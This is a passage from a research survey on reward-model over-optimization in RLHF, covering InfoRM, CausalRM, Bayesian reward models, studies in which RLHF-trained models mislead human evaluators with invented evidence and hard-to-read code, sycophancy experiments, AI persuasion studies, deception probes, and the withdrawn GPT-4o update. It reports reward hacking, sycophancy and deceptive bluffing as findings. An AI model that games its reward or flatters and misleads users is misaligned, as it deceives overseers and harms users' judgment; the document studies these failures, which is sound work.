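The first term is the information that $S$ provides about the choice. The second is what $S$ retains about the responses beyond that. Because $S$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, the second term equals $I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$, and the objective becomes

$$(1+\beta)\, I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S).$$

This is the bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues with a weight of $(1+\beta)/\beta$ on prediction. A larger $\beta$ means more compression here but less in their formula.

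Nobody can calculate these quantities directly for text, so Miao and colleagues maximize a lower bound. For each response, the backbone and an extra layer output a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\tau_k$ for each of several latent numbers. The method then draws

$$s_k = \mu_k + \tau_k \epsilon_k,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is random noise, and a small decoder network $g$ turns these numbers into a score. For a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$, training maximizes

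$$\log \sigma\big(g(s^w) - g(s^l)\big) - \beta \sum_{x \in \{w,l\}} D\big[p(S \mid x) \,\|\, \psi(S)\big].$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry objective. In the second, $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $\psi$ is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the same for every response. If $\psi$ has variance 1, each latent number costs

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu_k^2 + \tau_k^2 - 1 - \ln \tau_k^2\big).$$

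A number that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response incurs no penalty but is pure noise. One with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.82. Recording a feature is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the prediction of raters' choices by more than $\beta$ times its penalty.

### Over-optimized responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues then examined where responses lie in this compressed space before and after reinforcement learning. They took the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the starting model's responses and measured how far each new response $s$ was from them:

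$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

This *Mahalanobis distance* accounts for how much the original responses vary in each direction. If two independent latent numbers have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 identify over-optimized responses by looking for excessive caution, irrelevance, and verbose or repetitive text. They report that, for four language models on fifteen datasets, the flagged responses were much farther from the starting model's responses than the others were. The two groups overlapped when measured by ordinary straight-line distance, and outliers in a standard reward model's latent space didn't reliably correspond to over-optimized responses.

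Subtracting a multiple of the distance from the reward discourages the policy from producing outliers. A developer can also track the share of responses whose distance is so large that it would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. With a standard reward model, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, so a developer could use the rise to decide when to stop training.

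GPT-4 also compared the finished policies. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses on prompts from a dataset about avoiding harm, with ties omitted.

| Language model | InfoRM against a standard reward model | InfoRM against a standard reward model with a KL penalty | InfoRM with the distance penalty against a standard reward model with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 63.6 to 7.6 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
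| Llama3-8B | 69.2 to 6.5 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6 to 9.5 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7 to 5.9 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |

Most of InfoRM's large advantage in the first column disappears when the standard reward model is used with a KL penalty, its usual safeguard. InfoRM alone then loses more often than it wins for two of the four language models, but adding the distance penalty restores its lead. On prompts that ask for help, InfoRM clearly beats the standard model with a KL penalty even without the distance penalty.

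GPT-4 both flagged the over-optimized responses and picked the winners, so neither test would reveal a fault that GPT-4 misses. Miao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that its judgments agree well with people's, but people may miss the same fault.

InfoRM predicted preferences about as accurately as a standard reward model on new comparisons from the training datasets, and more accurately on other datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 40.6 to 46.9 percent for Llama2-7B, but only from 53.9 to 54.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

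### Distinctions the raters never made

A feature can be spurious in two ways. It may predict raters' choices in the training data by chance and fail to predict new choices by the same raters. Or it may predict their choices reliably without being something they value, as when raters mistake a confident tone for knowledge. A bottleneck discourages the first kind but keeps the second, because it is meant to retain whatever predicts the choices.

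It also cannot restore a distinction that is missing from the choices. Suppose two answers are alike except that one cites a real article and the other an invented one, and the raters don't look up either. Each answer then has the same chance of winning against any rival. By Armstrong's result, an optimal bottleneck encodes them in the same way, so they get the same score. Their distances from the starting model's responses also have the same distribution, so the outlier test can't distinguish them either. (The theorems of Lang and colleagues concern raters in this position.)

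Even visible parts of a response may matter little for predicting the labels. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off the ends of the responses in several preference datasets, trained reward models on what remained and tested them on a common benchmark:

| Share of each response kept for training | Accuracy, first dataset | Accuracy, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85 | 65.96 |
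| First 50 percent | 75.88 | 72.16 |
| First 40 percent | 76.35 | 69.71 |
| First 33 percent | – | 62.44 |
| First 25 percent | 69.92 | – |

Raters may well have read to the end, but if responses that begin well usually also end well, the beginning alone predicts their choice. A policy can still write a strong opening and a careless ending, and training on such labels does little to teach a reward model to distinguish that response from one that is good throughout. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve benchmark results while moving models further from human values.

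### Separating causes of preference from spurious features

Developers can try to remove a known bias directly, for example by penalizing long responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time shifts optimization pressure to other biases. It cites work that found length and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in nearly the same region of a reward model's internal space. Optimizing a policy to exploit either one also increased the other. Some of the correlation between length and reward is also legitimate, because longer responses can be more informative.

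Two methods from 2026 try to separate useful features from spurious ones without a list of the spurious ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the backbone's output into two sets of latent numbers, labeled causal and non-causal. The reward depends only on the causal set, which passes through an information bottleneck. A second network learns to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal set, and the encoder learns to make it fail. A decoder has to reconstruct the backbone's output from both sets together, so the encoder can't discard everything that doesn't affect the reward.

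The method, CausalRM, correctly predicted preferences about mathematical solutions 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for a standard reward model. On dialogue, the figures were 72.3 and 70.6 percent. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the policy trained with CausalRM correctly answered 74.0 percent of problems of familiar types, compared with 67.8 percent for the policy trained with the standard reward model. CausalRM's scores hardly changed with the length of a solution.

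In another test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred responses in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. They then added it to 30 percent of both the preferred and the rejected test responses. On familiar datasets, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM, compared with training on unaltered data.

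This result is encouraging, but the word "causal" promises more than the objective can provide. In the altered training data, the phrase is an excellent predictor. If the additions were independent, the preferred response is the one with the phrase in

$$\frac{0.8 \cdot 0.8}{0.8 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2} = 94\%$$

of the pairs where only one response has it. CausalRM's training pushes information that predicts choices out of the non-causal set and into the causal one, so nothing in its objective identifies this phrase as spurious. Its robustness must come from how the network learns under compression, which may not carry over to other features. The test also concerns a fixed phrase, not agreement with a user's false belief.

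Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead write the reward as a sum of factors:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\, \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k, \Phi_k \ge 0.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the strength of factor $k$ in a particular response, and $\Phi_k$ is its weight, which is the same for all responses. The method starts from probability distributions over both that favour small values, so most factors should have little effect unless the raters' choices support them. A factor that causes the model to make errors on some responses can then end up with a weight close to zero.

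With 40,000 training comparisons and a small backbone, the method raised accuracy on new comparisons from 68.8 to 74.2 percent. InfoRM reached 71.6 percent. Duan and colleagues also used a test set whose rejected responses are deliberately longer and better formatted than the preferred ones. On this set, a standard reward model chose correctly 33.6 percent of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.488. Their method reduced the correlation to 0.123.

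The evidence on policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train two language models and tested each on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points over the starting models, but averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the first model's gain comes from one set of trivia questions. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of responses, and the trained policy won 51 percent of the comparisons and lost 31 percent.

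Both papers also tested InfoRM and got worse results than Miao and colleagues had reported. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with InfoRM did about as well as the starting models. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, InfoRM was only slightly less accurate than a standard reward model at predicting preferences about mathematical solutions (66.1 against 67.9 percent), but the policy trained with it answered only 48.0 percent of problems correctly, compared with 66.9 percent for the starting model. Rivals may not have tuned InfoRM as well as its inventors did, and Miao and colleagues had trained policies for dialogue and summarization, not mathematics. Still, a reward model can be only slightly less accurate on recorded comparisons and yet fail badly when a policy is trained to maximize its scores.

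### Asking for new comparisons

A developer who finds such a failure can ask people about it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction to a reward function written by a person. In their example, a reward for high average speed, meant to improve traffic flow, can lead vehicles to block a motorway's on-ramps.

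Their algorithm trains a policy on the current reward function and collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. It then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far and repeats. The training loss discourages changes where the original function already ranks two behaviours correctly. Where it ranks them wrongly, the loss favours lowering the worse behaviour's reward over raising the better one's. On standard tests of over-optimization, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

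This adds new distinctions instead of compressing those already in the data, and it searches for them where the policy has made a bad outcome common. But the experiments took their labels from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, whereas people comparing a real citation with an invented one would have to start looking citations up.

### What the backbone knows and the score ignores

A reward model's backbone is usually pretrained on a large amount of text before it is trained on comparisons, so it may distinguish responses that get the same score. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) argues that reducing the hidden state to one number discards useful information, and uses the hidden state to help train policies. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models' internal states on six dimensions of preference.

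Fein and colleagues found signs of such hidden information in their study of hedging. They took the average hidden state for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones and scaled the result to a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from each hidden state $h$:

$$h_{null} = h - (p^\top h)\, p.$$

The reward models' preference for direct answers now depended on accuracy. Each model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, and hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly. This suggests that the hidden state contained information about whether the model was likely to be right, and that the penalty on hedging had masked it. Sycophancy was harder to correct by removing a single direction.

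Such interventions are more informative than inspecting the weights that produce the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calculated how much each component of two reward models contributed to the score through the final linear layer, then measured the effect of altering the components. Rankings of the components by contribution and by effect had average correlations of −0.256 and −0.027, so a component's apparent contribution did not predict its effect.

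Other language models provide clearer examples of information that training leaves unused. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) used only linear methods on a model's hidden states to classify mathematical reasoning as correct or incorrect, with about 80 percent accuracy. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) fitted one probe for the true answer and another for the answer the model would give. The probes showed that models sometimes encode a correct answer but output a different one.

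A model can still carry the relevant information after training that makes its answers worse. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to bluff on questions whose answers could not be derived from the information given. The study fitted a probe to each original model to distinguish derivable from underivable answers and applied it unchanged after training. In ten runs, a randomly chosen derivable case still scored higher than a randomly chosen underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time. But the average score for underivable cases had shifted to between 2 and 13, when any score above zero was supposed to mean "derivable". A designer who kept the old threshold would have misclassified many underivable cases as derivable.

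Such information helps with utility translation only if the designer attaches utility to something that uses it, because the score does not. If she compresses the hidden state to InfoRM's $S$, she may lose both the irrelevant details and the evidence that a citation is invented.

A probe for the truth can also be ambiguous in the same way as the two reporters of Christiano and colleagues. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines deception-detection probes fitted only on cases where the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes. When a trained model answered falsely, these probes ranked true and false answers almost exactly backwards, while probes fitted on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases ranked them perfectly. To fit probes on the mixture, someone has to supply deceptive cases and know the true answer in each.

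## Evidence from human evaluators and deployed assistants

To measure how often evaluators' verdicts miss something the evaluators care about, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the evaluators don't. Reading comprehension and programming both qualify, because someone with time to read the whole story can answer questions about it reliably, and a computer can run a program on many test inputs. Evaluators want to approve correct work and reject incorrect work, so researchers can count the evaluators' mistakes.

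### Judging under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both tasks to study how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects evaluators. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether they were judging the model from before or after training.

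The researchers took the correct reading answers from people who had worked without a time limit. They counted a program as correct if it passed every test in a prepared set, which had 34 tests on average.

One reading model learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and another from the general preferences of users on a website for comparing chatbots. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the few simple tests students wrote for themselves. Approval rose in all three settings, but the share of correct outputs barely improved.

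| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Error rate before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The error rates show how close the verdicts came to merging right and wrong answers. Suppose half the answers are right, and evaluators approve a share $a$ of the right ones and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Their error rate is then

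$$e = \tfrac12(1-a) + \tfrac12 b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a - b = 1 - 2e.$$

With general preferences, the gap between $a$ and $b$ falls from about 18 points to less than 4, so a statistic that predicted these verdicts would contain almost no information about which answers were right. With ratings of similar arguments, evaluators approve wrong answers about 17 points more often than right ones. An exact summary would still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but an agent that used approval as its utility would prefer the wrong ones.

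The evaluators spent at least as long checking the model's work after training as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and slightly longer on the later programs. But after training, the model's arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing, and its programs were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

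Asking more students would have helped less than one might expect. Two students' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, while a verdict and the truth had a correlation of 0.49. If correctness were the only thing the verdicts had in common, the first correlation would be $0.49^2 \approx 0.24$, so the students were also reacting in similar ways to something else. Whether a program passed the two simplest tests predicted their verdicts better than whether it was correct.

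### A failed replication

These results resemble what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, but ordinary training might not produce them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reading model had usually seen only the beginning of the story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward models had not seen the story at all, so they could only reward the model for sounding right.

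Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. They had too little computing time to repeat the other reading setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. On the programming task, they found roughly a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut off.

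The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information. They accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how often ordinary training has this effect.

The measurements of the human evaluators don't depend on how the misleading outputs came about. People who had three minutes to judge these particular answers approved most of the wrong ones. The replication also fits the theory of joint targets. A reward model without the story is like a viewer who sees only the camera image, and it began to distinguish right answers from wrong ones once it had the missing evidence. However, people with more time could answer all the reading questions. The experiment therefore provides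 little evidence about how well anyone would judge a question that nobody can answer.

### Length, references and agreement

A person's verdict can also depend on features that don't make an answer better. Wen and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who rated language models' answers over three rounds tended to treat density and a large number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

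Agreement with the reader has a similar effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which members of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read an AI system's reply that sided with either the writer or the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either affirmed their actions or did not.

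In both experiments, participants rated the agreeing system's answers about 9 percent higher for quality, trusted the system more, and were more willing to use it again. But it also made them more convinced that they (or the writer) had been right, and it reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28 percent in the first experiment and 10 percent in the second. Cheng and colleagues' later version, published in *Science* in 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

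If the forum was right about the first set of conflicts, participants rated worse advice above better advice. In the second experiment, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. Neither experiment had participants rate the advice again after hearing the other person's side, a rating that would have been closer to an idealized judgment.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one language model. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. In another test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Final accuracy was 81.9 percent for the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6 percent for the version with no special instructions, 44.7 percent for the version instructed to agree mildly with the user, and 8.7 percent for the version instructed to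 agree strongly.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. The accurate version, which had best resisted pressure, received the lowest ratings. On a five-point scale, it scored 0.64 points lower for satisfaction and 0.78 points lower for respect than the version without special instructions. The ratings of the other three versions did not differ significantly, although one had ended up right 60 percent of the time and another 9 percent.

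But the participants had little chance to notice this difference, because they discussed matters of opinion and never saw the accuracy test. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not just its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the way the accurate version disagreed with them. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their study can't separate these explanations or show that people would prefer less accurate answers. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions. Another language model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ detectably.

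Such results are hard to combine into one estimate because, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out, researchers define "sycophancy" differently. Some use it to mean agreement with false claims, while others use it to mean support for a user's actions or political views.

An assistant can also influence a verdict by selecting the evidence behind it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule about numbers from examples. Of those who got random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 percent discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who got examples from an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. If someone guesses "multiples of four" when the rule is "even numbers", the examples 4, 8 and 12 all fit the rule but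 don't reveal the mistake.

### Raters who disagree

So far, "the human verdict" has mostly meant one person's answer or an average, which can hide disagreement among raters. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) compared each rater's label with the majority label of the three raters for that item. The two matched 79.8 percent of the time for harmlessness and 76.7 percent for helpfulness, excluding items on which all three raters differed.

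These figures are high partly because each rater's own label counts towards the majority. When the raters split two to one, one of the three disagrees with the majority. A mismatch of 20.2 percent therefore means about $3 \times 20.2 \approx 61$ percent of the items had a split vote. For helpfulness, the figure is about 70 percent.

Experts disagree too. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), a paper on an AI counsellor for panic attacks, three experts each chose the better response in 50 pairs. Their agreement was 0.415, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. With so few pairs, the true value could plausibly be from 0.21 to 0.62.

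The effect of disagreement on the summary depends on why the raters disagree. If they want the same things but make random mistakes, their verdicts still favour the better outcome on average, although each verdict provides less information. If they want different things, pooling their verdicts can merge outcomes that every rater would distinguish, as in the example of the dam and the wild river.

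*PERSONAJUDGE* tested whether raters have stable individual tastes by giving language models eight examples of one rater's decisions and having them predict that rater's other labels. Accuracy was 50.1 percent for harmlessness and 52.5 percent for helpfulness, compared with 46.0 and 48.3 percent when the examples came from other raters. Some of the disagreement between raters therefore reflects lasting differences between people, though the models could detect these differences only slightly from eight examples.

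*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fitted preference functions to evaluators' scores and measured the error that remained. The error was 1.251 for people, 1.139 for the language model Llama 3.1 70b and 0.321 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but that alone doesn't justify replacing human evaluators with it. An evaluator can be perfectly consistent without tracking what people value, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

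### How far conversation can move a verdict

Even one person's judgment of a single outcome can change within minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Most of these conversations took about 15 minutes. Control participants chatted about a non-political topic.

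In the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by 13.9 points more than the control conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen and researched the topics in advance, raised it by 8.3 points. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

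The proposal was the same before and after each conversation, so a summary that predicts a person's later verdict must record whether she had such a conversation, even if she cares only about what the policy would do.

Some of the change may have come from learning, since the AI systems gave people many facts and arguments. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. People who can't tell a well-founded case from an unfounded one will give similar verdicts after hearing either.

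In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. In the conversations covered by this follow-up, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The later opinions aren't necessarily better informed, because people may have forgotten good reasons along with bad ones.

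Measuring what people do instead of what they say doesn't remove the problem. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither group's donations showed a detectable effect.

The participants were paid volunteers who exchanged text messages with strangers, so evaluators who know an AI system well, or who expect it to argue for its own work, might respond differently. The experiments also had no record of what each participant would have thought of the policy with full and accurate information, so they can show how far verdicts moved but not whether they moved closer to that judgment.

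### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The model update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using people's feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users, and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had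 weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If such ratings favour agreeable answers, the trial would favour an agreeable model too, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in the new reward.

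Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more influence and let volunteers try some updates early.

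This case shows that a company can add a human judgment to its training target, see approval hold up in a trial, and still get a model it considers worse. It doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because several things changed at once. The main source is the company itself, which had reasons to present the episode as a mistake it had understood and corrected.

Later models still tend to agree with their users. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, on two-answer questions where the user had stated an opinion. It chose the user's side 72 to 80 percent of the time, whereas a neutral model would average 50 percent. When a user said she really liked a piece of work, the model's feedback was more positive in 94.7 percent of comparisons, excluding ties.

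Not all users who recognise sycophancy want less of it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users reported that praise had become meaningless because the chatbot would endorse any position. Some lost motivation when they realised their confidence in their work rested on flattery. Others knew the chatbot was validating them and still valued the validation, and some said it helped their mental health.
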